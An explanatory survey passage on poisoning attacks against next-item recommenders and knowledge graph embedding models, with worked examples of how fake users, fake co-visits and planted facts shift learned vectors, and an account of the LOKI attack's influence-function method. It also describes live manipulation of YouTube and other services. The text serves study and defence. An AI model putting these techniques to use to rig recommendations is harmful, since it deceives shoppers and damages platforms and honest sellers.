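# Poisoning attacks on next-item recommendation and knowledge graph embedding systems

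## How the two kinds of model learn, and what a poisoning attacker can change

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, changes or removes some of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Next-item recommenders and knowledge graph embedding (KGE) models are vulnerable because outsiders supply much of their data. A next-item recommender, or sequential recommender, takes the items a user has chosen so far, in time order, and ranks the items the user may choose next. Anyone with an account at an online shop can add to the training data of the shop's recommender by clicking, buying or reviewing. A KGE model learns from a knowledge graph, a large store of facts such as (Albert Einstein, profession, scientist), and estimates which further facts are plausible. Freebase, a well-known graph, accepted contributions from ordinary users.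 *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), the first study of poisoning against KGE models, takes this openness as its starting point.

Attackers are often motivated by money. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, cite a press report that one extra star in a product's rating can raise the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. A place in the list that a shop shows to every visitor is presumably valuable to the seller too.

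### From a shopping history to a ranked list

Suppose a shopper has bought a tent, a sleeping bag and a camping stove, in that order. The recommender stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every item in the catalogue. A neural network called the encoder combines the vectors of the three purchases into a single user vector. The recommender then scores each candidate item by taking the dot product of the user vector and the item's vector, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, with made-up vectors of two numbers each, suppose the user vector is (0.8, 0.3). A gas canister at (1.0, 0.4) scores 0.80 + 0.12 = 0.92, a headlamp at (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.78, and a crime novel at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.35. The recommender ranks items by score, so the canister comes first and the novel last.

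*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, the standard model of this type. Its encoder adds a second learned vector to each item's vector to represent the item's position in the history. It then applies self-attention, which computes for each position a weighted sum over that item and the earlier ones. An old purchase can therefore outweigh a recent one when it predicts better. The model reads only the latest 200 actions in a history on the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, and the latest 50 on the sparser datasets. SASRec remains the field's default starting point, according to Huang (2025) in *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm*.

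Training cuts each history into small prediction tasks, such as predicting the sleeping bag from the tent, then the stove from the tent and the sleeping bag. For each task, the training procedure raises the score of the item that came next and lowers the score of an item drawn at random from those the user never chose. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows how this changes the table of vectors. Each step moves the vector of the item that came next towards the user vector and the vector of the random item away from it.

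A poisoner exploits that movement. For example, a group of fake accounts can buy camping gear and then the crime novel. Each of these histories pulls the novel's vector towards campers' user vectors. If the novel's vector moves from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.9), its score for the real shopper above rises from 0.35 to 0.99, and the novel overtakes the gas canister. The attacker never changed that shopper's history. As Huang points out, SASRec doesn't use a user's identity in its computation. The scores depend on the user's history and on parameters learned from real and fake users' data together.

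The usual metric is the hit ratio, HR@K, which can measure either a recommender's accuracy or an attack's success. For accuracy, it is the share of users whose true next item, held back from training, appears in their top K recommendations. For an attack, it is the share of users whose top K include the target item, which the attacker wants to promote. If the target item ranks 3rd, 48th, 10th, 212th and 11th for five users, two of the five have it in their top ten, so HR@10 is 40 percent. If the attacker cares only about the first three users, the share is two out of three. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the LOKI attack, counts only the users the attacker cares about and calls the result the display rate.

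A model's accuracy score depends a good deal on how many items it has to rank. Kang and McAuley report an HR@10 of 0.82 on MovieLens-1M, but they rank each true item against only 100 random ones. A random ranking would put the true item in the top 10 about 10 percent of the time in that test, and about 0.3 percent of the time against the full list of 3,416 films. Huang warns that such sampled scores can disagree with those from an exact ranking.

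### From a fact to a score

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A purchase also fits this form, as (user, bought, item), and Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, list recommender systems among the examples of data that their method might model. Unlike purchase data, a knowledge graph has many relations. DBpedia and YAGO hold millions of entities and facts but are still far from complete, as *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2017) notes. People train knowledge graph embedding (KGE) models largely to fill in the missing facts.

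TransE, the model of Bordes and colleagues, gives every entity and relation a vector and treats the relation as a step from head to tail. If the triple (h, r, t) is true, h + r should be close to t. For example, if Einstein is at (0.6, 0.8) and the relation "profession" is the step (0.1, −0.2), their sum is (0.7, 0.6). With "scientist" at (0.8, 0.6), the distance (adding up the gaps in each coordinate) is 0.1. "Painter" at (0, 1) is 1.1 away, so the model scores the triple (Einstein, profession, painter) as far less plausible.

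To train TransE, one takes a true triple, swaps its head or its tail for a random entity, and demands that the false version be worse by some margin. The penalty is

margin + distance of the true triple − distance of the false triple,

or zero if that number is negative. With a margin of 1, "painter" costs 1 + 0.1 − 1.1 = 0 and causes no change. An entity such as "composer" at (1, 0), only 0.9 away, costs 0.2, and the training step shifts the vectors to widen the gap. The procedure has no means of checking whether a triple in the training set is true. A planted fact gets the same treatment as a real one.

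DistMult, which Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, proposed, multiplies where TransE adds. Its score is

h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + …,

and a higher score means a more plausible fact. Keep the same entities and let "profession" now be (1, 0.5). "Scientist" scores 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72 and "painter" 0.40. The formula gives the same answer if head and tail change places, so DistMult cannot tell a relation from its inverse, and (scientist, profession, Einstein) also scores 0.72. It did well all the same. On FB15k, a benchmark cut from Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, Yang and colleagues found the right entity in the top ten in 57.7 percent of cases, against 53.9 percent for TransE. Bordes and colleagues had reported 47.1 percent for TransE on the same data, and Yang and colleagues put the gap between the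 two TransE figures down mainly to a different training algorithm. A choice of that sort can thus move the score by nearly seven points with no attacker present, so the fair comparison for a poisoned model is a clean run of the same code.

The test behind these figures is link prediction. The evaluator hides the tail of a true triple, has the model score every entity as a replacement, and records the rank of the correct one. The same is done for the head. Careful evaluations first remove other true answers from the ranking, so that the model isn't penalized for placing one correct fact above another. Two averages summarize the ranks. Hits@10 is the share of cases in which the correct entity ranks in the top ten, and MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of one divided by the rank. For ranks of 1, 4 and 20, Hits@10 is 2/3 and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.43. An attack can look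 severe on one measure and harmless on the other. For example, if it pushes the first entity from rank 1 to rank 5, MRR drops to 0.17 while Hits@10 stays at 2/3.

### Two problems, one inside the other

The attacker faces the same mathematical task in both settings. Here D is the clean data, P is the attacker's changes and θ is the model's parameters.

Outer problem: choose P, within the budget, to make the attacker's objective A(θ*) as large as possible.

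Inner problem: θ* is the θ that minimises the training loss on D after the changes P.

In the inner problem, the victim trains the model as usual, unaware of the attack. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for what to plant, and each candidate P results in its own trained model θ*. For a KGE model, A might be the implausibility of one chosen fact. For a recommender, the natural choice is the hit ratio of the target item, but it changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for the search. Tang and colleagues use a smooth substitute. They turn each user's scores into probabilities over the catalogue and maximise the logarithm of the target item's probability, summed over all normal users.

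The search takes a lot of computation, partly because the choices are discrete. A fake user either clicks an item or does not, so the number of possible attacks is 2 to the power of (fake users × items). In the main experiment of Tang and colleagues, which used check-ins from the location service Gowalla, there were 131 fake users and about 14,000 venues, so the exponent is roughly 1.8 million. This count ignores the order of the clicks, which a sequential model also uses. Knowledge graphs also give an attacker many options. On FB15k, an attacker adding a single triple with a given head can choose from about 20 million combinations of relation and tail.

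The attacker would also have to train a model on a candidate P to learn what it achieves, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that retraining an online recommender once takes a few hours to days. Some attacks avoid this by holding the model's parameters fixed while searching for good poison, as *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) explains. This shortcut ignores the planted data's effect on training, which is how poisoning works.

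Tang and colleagues measured how a related shortcut affects an attack. The slope of the attacker's objective has a direct part and a part that runs through the trained parameters, and all four earlier studies they examined had left out the second. Computing that second part exactly requires storing the parameters at every training step, so memory and time grow with the length of training. On artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, tracing all 100 training steps brought the target item's HR@10 to 0.568, while tracing only the last 5 percent brought it to 0.368. No outsider could expect to control one fake account for every nine real ones, so these figures are useful for comparing methods but not for estimating realistic damage. With another type of model, tracing every step did not give the best result, and Tang and colleagues suspect that a little noise helps the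 search escape poor solutions.

Most practical attacks approximate the effect of poisoned data on the victim model. They either search for that data using a surrogate model, which the attacker trains locally to stand in for the victim model, or use an influence function to estimate the effect of an added example without retraining.

### Attacks that look similar

In an evasion attack, the attacker gives an already trained model an input designed to mislead it, without changing the model's parameters. For a recommender, that input is a user's history, so the attacker would have to get into somebody else's account, which Tang and colleagues regard as a separate security problem.

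Recommender researchers usually call tampering with real users' histories profile pollution. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) showed early on that it could work on three popular web services without the user or the provider noticing. The term now covers both evasion and data poisoning. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021), the attacker appends items to a user's log and queries the model without retraining it, which is evasion. In *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker appends items before the model trains, and in *Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker replaces a few items in some of the training histories with the target item. Both of these attacks are also data poisoning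 because the model learns from the altered histories, but they don't use fake users.

Su and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that large numbers of fake accounts are impractical to obtain. That may be true, but pollution requires malware on people's devices or some way of forging their requests. Du and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the model, has all the training data and finishes the attack before training begins.

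Federated training gives attackers another route. Users' devices keep their own data, train a copy of the model and send parameter updates to a server, which merges them. A malicious device can send a false update directly, without finding data that would produce it. *Spattack* (2025) covers federated recommenders. An attacker who is limited to buying, clicking or editing can affect the model only through the victim's own training.

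### Goals, knowledge and budgets

*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) sorts attacks by aim into push attacks, which promote an item, nuke attacks, which demote one, and random vandalism, which makes recommendations so bad that people stop using the system. Most research concerns promotion, partly because an attacker can demote an item by promoting enough others to push it off the list. But this can require many promotions. To push an item from first place out of a top ten, the attacker must lift ten others above it. In a knowledge graph, the equivalents of promotion and demotion are making a target fact look more or less plausible.

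An attacker may know about the model, the data or both, but the usual labels mainly describe knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker sees the victim model's architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker sees neither. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) places a gray-box attacker, with partial access, between the two. But a "black-box" attacker may still have every user's history, as in the LOKI paper. *Spattack* calls that assumption often unrealistic, because interaction data are typically sparse, scattered or private. Tang and colleagues had already defended it on the grounds that reviews on Amazon and follows on Twitter are public. Zhao and colleagues take a middle position, which seems the most defensible for a shop. They assume that a minority of users publish reviews and that the attacker sees only those users' histories.

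White-box experiments are useful for estimating the worst case, which is why *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) focuses on them. They can be poor forecasts, because poisoned data that works on the attacker's own model may fail on a different one.

An attacker's budget is measured in fake users, actions per fake user, or facts added and deleted. Attacks on recommenders conventionally add fake users equal to 1 percent of the real ones, and *Unveiling Vulnerabilities* also allows each fake user no more actions than an average user. On MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, 1 percent is 60 accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that it is 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, and platforms limit how many accounts one device or address may register. They cap their own attacker at 0.1 percent and go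 as low as 0.05 percent, or 500 accounts per million users. They acknowledge that a small budget does not help those accounts get past bot detection or fraud checks.

The table sets out what several attackers may see and do.

| Attack | Training data seen | Model known | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, LOKI | All users' histories | No; limited feedback | Fake users with a capped number of actions |
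| Mao and colleagues | Part | No | Fake users, at most 0.1% of the user base |
| Zhao and colleagues | Published histories only | No; may query it | Fake users, 1% of the user base |
| Yue and colleagues | None | Architecture, in the main setting; may query it | Fake users, or items appended to real histories |
| Du and colleagues | All users' histories | Yes | A few items appended to each real history |
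| Zhang and colleagues, KGE | The whole graph | Yes, through embeddings trained on clean data | A few facts added or deleted per target |

### Adding purchases and editing facts

An outsider attacking a shop's recommender can usually only add data, because the purchase records of real customers sit on the company's servers. The attacker's fake users have to outweigh those records. Someone who edits a public knowledge graph can also delete the true facts that hold an entity's vector in place. In their study of knowledge graph embedding, Zhang and colleagues allowed 8 added or 4 deleted facts per target on FB15k, and 6 added or 1 deleted on WN18, a graph of word meanings. They attacked 100 target facts at once, so 8 additions per target came to 800 triples, under 0.2 percent of FB15k's training set.

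How strongly the clean data constrain a vector varies more between datasets than between the two kinds of model. An item in the Amazon Beauty data that Kang and McAuley used has 6.9 recorded actions on average, and a film in MovieLens-1M has 289. According to Bordes and colleagues' counts, an entity appears in an average of about 7 training facts in the WordNet data and about 65 in FB15k. When an item or entity has only seven clean examples, a handful of planted ones can make up a large part of what the model learns about it. An obscure product or a little-known person may have far fewer than seven.

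The two attackers also run different risks of discovery. A shop can look for unusual accounts, because each fake user leaves a whole history. A graph's maintainers would more likely check the facts around an entity that matters to them. That check can reveal changes made directly to the entity but not changes to its neighbours, so Zhang and colleagues also designed indirect attacks. These needed more changes per target, with 60 additions or 20 deletions on FB15k.

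## Faking co-occurrence between items, in experiments and on real platforms

An attacker can promote an item by making it look as if people who choose certain other items also choose it. The attacker needs only accounts that click or buy the items together, not access to the recommender. Groups of fraudsters do this on shopping sites, and researchers have done it on YouTube. Whether it works depends largely on which other items the accounts choose, and a single training step shows why.

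### One training step

Many recommenders learn by Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) introduced in *BPR*. The method assumes that a user prefers every item they have chosen to every item they haven't. Training repeatedly draws a user, an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not. The loss for one draw is

−ln σ(Δ), with Δ = u·i − u·j.

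Here u, i and j are the vectors of the user and the two items, so Δ is the gap between the two scores. The function σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) turns the gap into a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that the user prefers i. The gradient of the loss with respect to i is −(1 − σ(Δ))u. Training moves against the gradient, so

new i = i + α(1 − σ(Δ))u,

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. The vector of j moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. (The full method also shrinks all vectors slightly at each step, which is left out here.)

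The user vector determines the direction of the step, and the size of the step depends on the model's error. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.95 when i scores 3 points below j and 0.05 when i scores 3 points above j. An obscure target item therefore moves fast at first and more slowly as the attack succeeds. Zhao and colleagues used a different loss, binary cross-entropy, in their experiments, but they note that it moves the vectors in the same way.

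In the previous section's example, the camper's user vector is (0.8, 0.3) and the crime novel's vector is (0.1, 0.9), so the novel's score is 0.35. A fake user copies the camper's purchases and then buys the novel, so the fake user's vector is also (0.8, 0.3). If the randomly drawn item j also scores 0.35, Δ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, far larger than usual so that the movement is visible, the step is 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.8, 0.3) = (0.08, 0.03). The novel moves to (0.18, 0.93), and its score for every real camper rises to 0.42.

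If ten such fake users train the model in the same batch, their steps add up to (0.8, 0.3). The novel moves to (0.9, 1.2) and scores 1.08, above the gas canister's 0.92. If the ten fake users instead buy unrelated things before the novel, such as guitar strings or baby clothes, their vectors point in different directions, such as (−0.7, 0.4) and (0.1, −0.9). If these ten vectors add up to (0.5, 0.2) instead of (8, 3), the novel moves by only (0.05, 0.02), and its score for campers rises from 0.35 to 0.40, which is a smaller increase than one well-aimed account would produce. The vectors may cancel less completely in a trained model, because real user vectors can share a direction.

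The derivative of Δ with respect to u is i − j, so training pushes the user vector towards the novel and away from the random item. Because a sequential recommender builds the user vector from the items in the history, the same training step also moves the vectors of the tent and the sleeping bag a little towards the novel. The novel's vector moves towards the campers' vectors.

### Random and popular companions

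The simplest methods for creating fake users ignore all this. In a random attack, each fake user chooses the target item and fills the rest of the history with random items. In a bandwagon attack, the fillers are popular items, on the theory that the target will benefit from their popularity. Researchers developed such attacks years ago for rating-based recommenders. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues already warned that a system open to the public cannot readily tell attackers from ordinary users.

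Both recipes have almost no effect on sequential models. Zhao and colleagues tried them on three categories of Amazon products, with fake users equal to 1 percent of the real ones and an unpopular item as the target. The models attacked were SASRec and CL4SRec, which adds a second, self-supervised training task. The target's HR@10 never exceeded 0.0009. It reached that level in a bandwagon attack on CL4SRec in the sports category, where it was 0.0006 without any attack. The difference is about 11 people out of 35,598, for about 356 fake accounts. Zhao and colleagues' own attack, which learns what to inject, raised HR@10 to between 0.03 and 0.06 with the same number of accounts. LOKI, covered in the next section, also learns its sequences and improves on fixed recipes.

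The attack fails because its fake users pull the target item in too many directions, not because there are too few pulls. The beauty category has 12,101 items and about 198,500 recorded actions. If training draws one random item j for each action, it draws the target fewer than 20 times in a full pass over the data, and each draw pushes the target away from a real user. The roughly 220 fake users each pull the target towards themselves at least once, so the pulls outnumber the pushes by more than ten to one.

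Popular fillers should scatter less than random ones, since the fake users' histories overlap. But they pull the target toward items that people of every taste buy, such as a best-selling phone charger, so a history made up of bestsellers doesn't match any particular user's preferences. Zhao and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason the bandwagon attack performed poorly. Competition probably also weakens the attack, because a shopper whose history looks like the fake ones is a good prospect for every other bestseller too, and thousands of real histories support those.

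Simple fake users may disturb a recommender even without promoting anything. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, added fake users with no target, numbering from 1 to 20 percent of the real users. Some chose items at random, some favoured popular items, some favoured unpopular ones, and some stuck to a single film genre. Betello trained SASRec and GRU4Rec, a recurrent neural network that reads a history one item at a time, on two sets of MovieLens film ratings and two sets of Foursquare check-ins, from New York and Tokyo.

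Accuracy for the real users held up fairly well. On the smaller MovieLens set, GRU4Rec's NDCG@20, a score that rises as the true next item ranks higher, stayed between roughly 0.40 and 0.43 even with one fake user for every five real ones. On MovieLens-1M, fake fans of a single genre seemed to make SASRec slightly more accurate. *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders* (2026) likewise reports that some fake orders act as useful extra training data.

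The recommendation lists changed much more. Betello compared each user's lists before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For GRU4Rec on MovieLens-1M, the index was about 0.35, so about ten of the 20 items in a list remained. On the Tokyo check-ins, SASRec's lists before and after shared almost no items.

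It isn't clear how much of this the fake users caused. Retraining a neural network can change its lists even if the data stay the same, and Betello describes no comparison between two clean runs. On MovieLens-1M, the index stayed between 0.34 and 0.37 as the share of fake users rose from 1 to 20 percent. If the fake users were responsible, one would expect twenty times as many to do visibly more damage. On the smaller MovieLens set, the lists changed more as the number of fake users grew, so the effect there is probably real. But the changes had no direction an attacker could use. Popular items made up 5.73 percent of the recommendations on that set without fake users, and 5.68 percent after Betello added fake users who favoured popular items.

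Pairing the target with a better-chosen item can make up for a small number of fake accounts. Mao and colleagues look for an item that is easy to promote to the intended audience. They train a surrogate model, try one round of poisoning for each candidate item, and keep the one that lowers the attack's loss the most. The fake users then choose both this item and the target, and the attack promotes both at once. One test used Amazon book data and a matrix factorization model, a non-sequential recommender that learns one vector per user and one per item. With 10 fake users, or 0.1 percent, the target reached the top 20 for 1.14 percent of the intended users. The injection attack of Tang and colleagues, with the same number of accounts, reached none.

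The book results are all multiples of 0.0952 percent, which would fit a test group of about 1,050 users, so 1.14 percent may be only a dozen people. The gains on MovieLens-1M are hard to distinguish from chance. Two clean versions of the same model put the target in the top 20 for 5.36 and 5.82 percent of users, and the attack with 0.05 percent fake users, a single account on that dataset, reached 6.20 percent.

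### Fake co-visits

A list headed "People who viewed this also viewed" can be built without learned vectors, by counting how often the same visitor looks at two items. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) made the first systematic study of faking those counts and tested the attack on live services.

YouTube's published method calculates the similarity of two videos by dividing the number of their co-visits by the product of their total visits. Amazon's divides by the square root of that product. The division keeps the most popular items from filling every list, but it also means that an item with few visits needs few co-visits to look similar to another item. YouTube's method therefore also excludes items whose visits fall below a threshold.

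The attacker picks some anchor items, on whose pages the target should appear. A script then opens the target and an anchor one after the other, again and again. Under YouTube's formula, the target gets onto the anchor's list when

(c + m) / (v + m) > c′ / v′.

Here m is the number of fake co-visits, c is the target's real co-visits with the anchor, and v is the target's total visits. On the right, c′ and v′ are the same counts for the item that now holds the lowest rank the attacker would accept. The anchor's own visits cancel out. Suppose the target has 1,000 visits, none of them shared with the anchor. If the item at that rank shares 50 of its 1,000 visits with the anchor, the attacker needs 53 fake co-visits. If it shares 300, the attacker needs 429.

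Each anchor thus requires a certain number of fake co-visits and has a value, which Yang and colleagues set at the anchor's share of all visits to the site. They use linear programming to find the most valuable set of anchors within the attacker's budget of fake co-visits. The most popular anchor is often a poor choice, because the items on its list tend to share many visits with it. Suppose that one page with 20,000 visits requires 1,000 fake co-visits, while pages with 4,000 visits require 100 each. The same 1,000 fake co-visits would cover ten of the smaller pages and reach twice the audience. The calculation ignores the fact that fake visits for one anchor also raise the target's total, v, which lowers its similarity to all the other anchors.

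How well an attacker can work out the prices depends on what the site reveals. Yang and colleagues consider three levels of knowledge:

- With high knowledge, the attacker has all the co-visit counts and the popularity threshold, perhaps from an insider.
- With medium knowledge, the attacker sees the recommendation lists and each item's view count, as on YouTube. The attacker estimates an upper limit for each price, injects co-visits gradually and stops when the target appears.
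- With low knowledge, the attacker sees only the lists, as on eBay and Amazon. The attacker guesses view counts from public signs such as the number of reviews, and corrects the guesses after each success or failure.

Yang and colleagues first simulated a site with 100,000 items, where an attacker could use 5,000 fake co-visits to get a new item into other items' top five. An attacker with low knowledge gained almost a third as much exposure as one with high knowledge. At every knowledge level, the optimised attack beat one that picked anchors at random and one that picked them in order of popularity, starting with the most popular. Even with 10,000 fake co-visits, the pages that newly listed the target drew at most about 0.3 percent of the site's visits. Replacing exact view counts with ranges 2,000 wide cut the exposure from a medium-knowledge attack by about 40 percent.

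Yang and colleagues ran the live tests from a single computer, behind a commercial VPN that cost about 10 dollars a month and had more than 100 servers around the world. They spent a week estimating the missing numbers, then attacked five services for three weeks. On each service, they chose 20 items at random to promote and 20 to demote. They faked only views, because faking purchases would have meant paying for the goods.

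| Service | Places on the list | Accounts used | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Result for promoted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | None reported | 2,400 | On the lists of over 200 videos each, on average |
| eBay | 5 | 10 fake | 2,400 | Fewer lists, and a smaller share of attempts succeeded, than on YouTube |
| Amazon | 4 | None reported | 3,000 | Some lists changed |
| Yelp | 3 | Several fake | 3,000 | On the lists of over 20 restaurants each, on average |
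| LinkedIn | Not given | 5 real | Not given | On about 15 more lists each, on average |

On YouTube, the script played each video for about three minutes to make the site more likely to count the view. More than half of the chosen anchors then listed the promoted video. Together, those anchors had over 600,000 past views per promoted video, which indicates the size of the possible audience but not how many people later saw or clicked the recommendation. Yang and colleagues used only anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views, because more popular ones would have taken more time or computing power than they had. They also registered 25 accounts as victims and got chosen videos into those accounts' personal recommendations, knowing only which videos each account had liked or subscribed to.

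This is direct evidence that an outsider could change what real platforms recommended, although Yang and colleagues describe no control group. They also chose anchors related to the target by keyword or category, so a few of the new listings might have appeared without the attack, but more than 200 per video is far too many to explain that way. The Amazon result is the least certain. Amazon shows the view-based list only for items with few recent sales and a purchase-based list for the rest, and Yang and colleagues dropped the anchors whose lists switched during the test. On Yelp, some entries never moved, perhaps because a sponsor had paid for them.

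The result is also old. Google's researchers had by then described a neural recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues said it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which Gong later wrote with Huang, Mu and others, studies attacks on neural models. The live experiment's result may not apply to those models, because every fake visit raises a co-visit count, whoever makes it, while a neural recommender also uses the visitor's other choices.

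### Fake clicks on shopping platforms

Evidence about commercial fraud is of another kind. It documents fake activity, often in large amounts, but seldom where the product ranked afterwards.

The closest match to the experiments comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Groups of people click on popular products and on a low-quality product they want to sell, so that the site will associate the two. This is in effect a bandwagon attack carried out for profit, and Li, Li and colleagues (2021) call it the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*.

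*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses data on about 3.09 million links between Taobao customers and products. Two of its eight authors gave Alibaba as an affiliation. Experts assigned most of the labels, which mark 0.62 percent of the links, or about 19,000, as fraudulent and 3.53 percent as legitimate. The remaining 96 percent are unlabelled. If the labels are right, at least 0.62 percent of the links in this dataset are fraudulent, but the rate for Taobao as a whole can't be reliably estimated from that figure. A second dataset, from a public competition on detecting the same attack, has 1.05 million links, of which 2.86 percent are labelled as fraudulent.

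Yu and colleagues measured how well their software finds the fake clicks. They did not measure whether the clicks moved the products up anyone's list, so the data establish that people try this on a large scale and leave open how often it pays. (The same paper also tests for groups that post fake ratings, but there the researchers simulated the fraudsters themselves, on data from Bitcoin trading sites.)

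Fraudsters rely on bestsellers even though the bandwagon attack did badly against SASRec, possibly because they are targeting a different kind of recommender. If a recommender builds its lists by counting co-visits, enough fake clicks will put an unrelated product on a bestseller's page, which many people see. This could be worth it to the seller even if the clicks cost more than necessary, as they did in the simulations of Yang and colleagues. Some sellers may instead be paying for a service that doesn't work, and the published figures aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

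Sellers also buy activity from real people. *Detecting Crowdturfing 'Add to Favorites' Activities in Online Shopping* describes sellers who organise crowd workers to add an item to their favourites, because many shopping search engines treat favourites as a sign of popularity. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* describes merchants who use fake visits and purchases for the same purpose. Both papers concern search rankings, and they are better evidence of the sellers' aims than of their results. But a recommender that trains on the same clicks and purchases would also learn from them, whatever the seller intended.

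The crowd workers are ordinary shoppers most of the time. Their accounts have genuine histories in which the paid action is one entry among many, whereas in most experiments the attacker writes a fake user's whole history. A shop that deleted suspicious accounts would therefore also delete a good deal of real data. The genuine histories may also make the poison more effective. A camper who is paid to buy the crime novel pulls it towards other campers, as the well-aimed fake users did in the example above, but the attacker doesn't have to work out what a camper's history looks like.

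## How the LOKI attack learns which sequences to inject

In the previous section's example, the most effective fake user copied a camper's purchases and then bought the crime novel. LOKI, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, automates the search for such purchase histories. The attacker picks target items and target users, and a program learns by trial and error which items the fake users should choose and in what order. The trials run on the attacker's own computer because a real platform retrains its recommender on its own schedule and limits how often outsiders can see the results, so nobody could run thousands of trials on it.

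LOKI uses a group of locally trained recommenders as a stand-in for the victim model. An influence function estimates how much a fake sequence would change their scores, and a neural network learns from those estimates which sequences to inject.

### Standing in for the victim model

The attacker trains several types of recommender on the platform's user histories. For a given user, each of the M models ranks every item, and LOKI combines the ranks into one score for each item i:

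score(i) = −(1/M) × (w₁·rank₁(i) + … + w_M·rank_M(i)).

The weights w set how much each model counts, and the minus sign gives the highest scores to items near the top of the lists. For example, if two models both have a weight of 1, a novel they rank 4th and 10th scores −7 and a headlamp they rank 2nd and 20th scores −11, so the novel ranks higher. Ranks are easier to combine than raw scores, which can be on different scales in different models.

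Zhang and colleagues expect poison that works on one recommender to work on another if the two give similar recommendations. Ideally, the weights would make the combined ranking match the victim's, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe how to fit them. Tang and colleagues tested their own attack on models other than the one they had designed it for, and report that such transfer has limits.

### Estimating the effect of planted data

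LOKI uses an influence function to estimate each fake sequence's effect without retraining the local models. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made them practical for larger machine-learning models.

For a sequential model, one training example is a stretch of history together with the item that came next, so a fake user with 15 actions adds 14 examples. The clean model's parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over the N real examples,

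R(θ) = (1/N) × (L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)).

Now add a planted example z with a small weight ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). If ε is 1/N, the minimum is the same as for ordinary training on all N + 1 examples. Call the new minimum θ̂ + Δ. The slope there is zero, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

When Δ is small, the slope of R at the new point is roughly its slope at θ̂ plus HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope of R at θ̂ is zero, because θ̂ was already a minimum. The slope of L changes a little too, but that change is multiplied by ε and is small enough to ignore. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

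Δ ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient ∇L is the pull of the planted example, and H is the resistance of the real data. To get the effect on a recommendation, multiply by the gradient of f, the score that the model gives the target item for a target user:

change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A model with a single parameter shows how good the estimate is. Suppose campers have faced 100 choices between the crime novel and a gas canister, and they picked the novel 20 times. The model's only parameter is θ, and it predicts that a camper picks the novel with probability σ(θ), where σ is the function from the previous section. The best fit is σ(θ) = 0.2, which means θ = ln(20/80) = −1.386. For one planted choice of the novel, the gradient is −(1 − 0.2) = −0.8. The curvature is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The formula gives

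Δ ≈ −(1/100) × (−0.8)/0.16 = 0.05.

Retraining on 21 choices of the novel and 80 of the canister gives θ = ln(21/80), a true change of 0.049.

With many parameters, the division by 0.16 becomes multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian matrix. The dataset that Zhang and colleagues used has 22,363 users and 12,101 items. A model that stores 50 numbers for each user and item has about 1.7 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 3 trillion entries.

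Fortunately, the attacker never has to write the Hessian down. The product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move a little in the direction v, and software can compute this Hessian-vector product in about the time that an ordinary gradient takes. One of the methods that Koh and Liang describe uses these products to find H⁻¹v. It starts with t = v and keeps replacing t with v + t − Ht. When t stops changing, Ht equals v, so t is H⁻¹v. In the example above, v is 0.8 in size and H is 0.16, so t runs through 0.8, 1.47, 2.04 and so on up to 5. Dividing by 100 gives 0.05 again. To save time, each step estimates Ht from one or a few randomly drawn training examples. (The method requires scaling the loss first if its curvature is above 1.)

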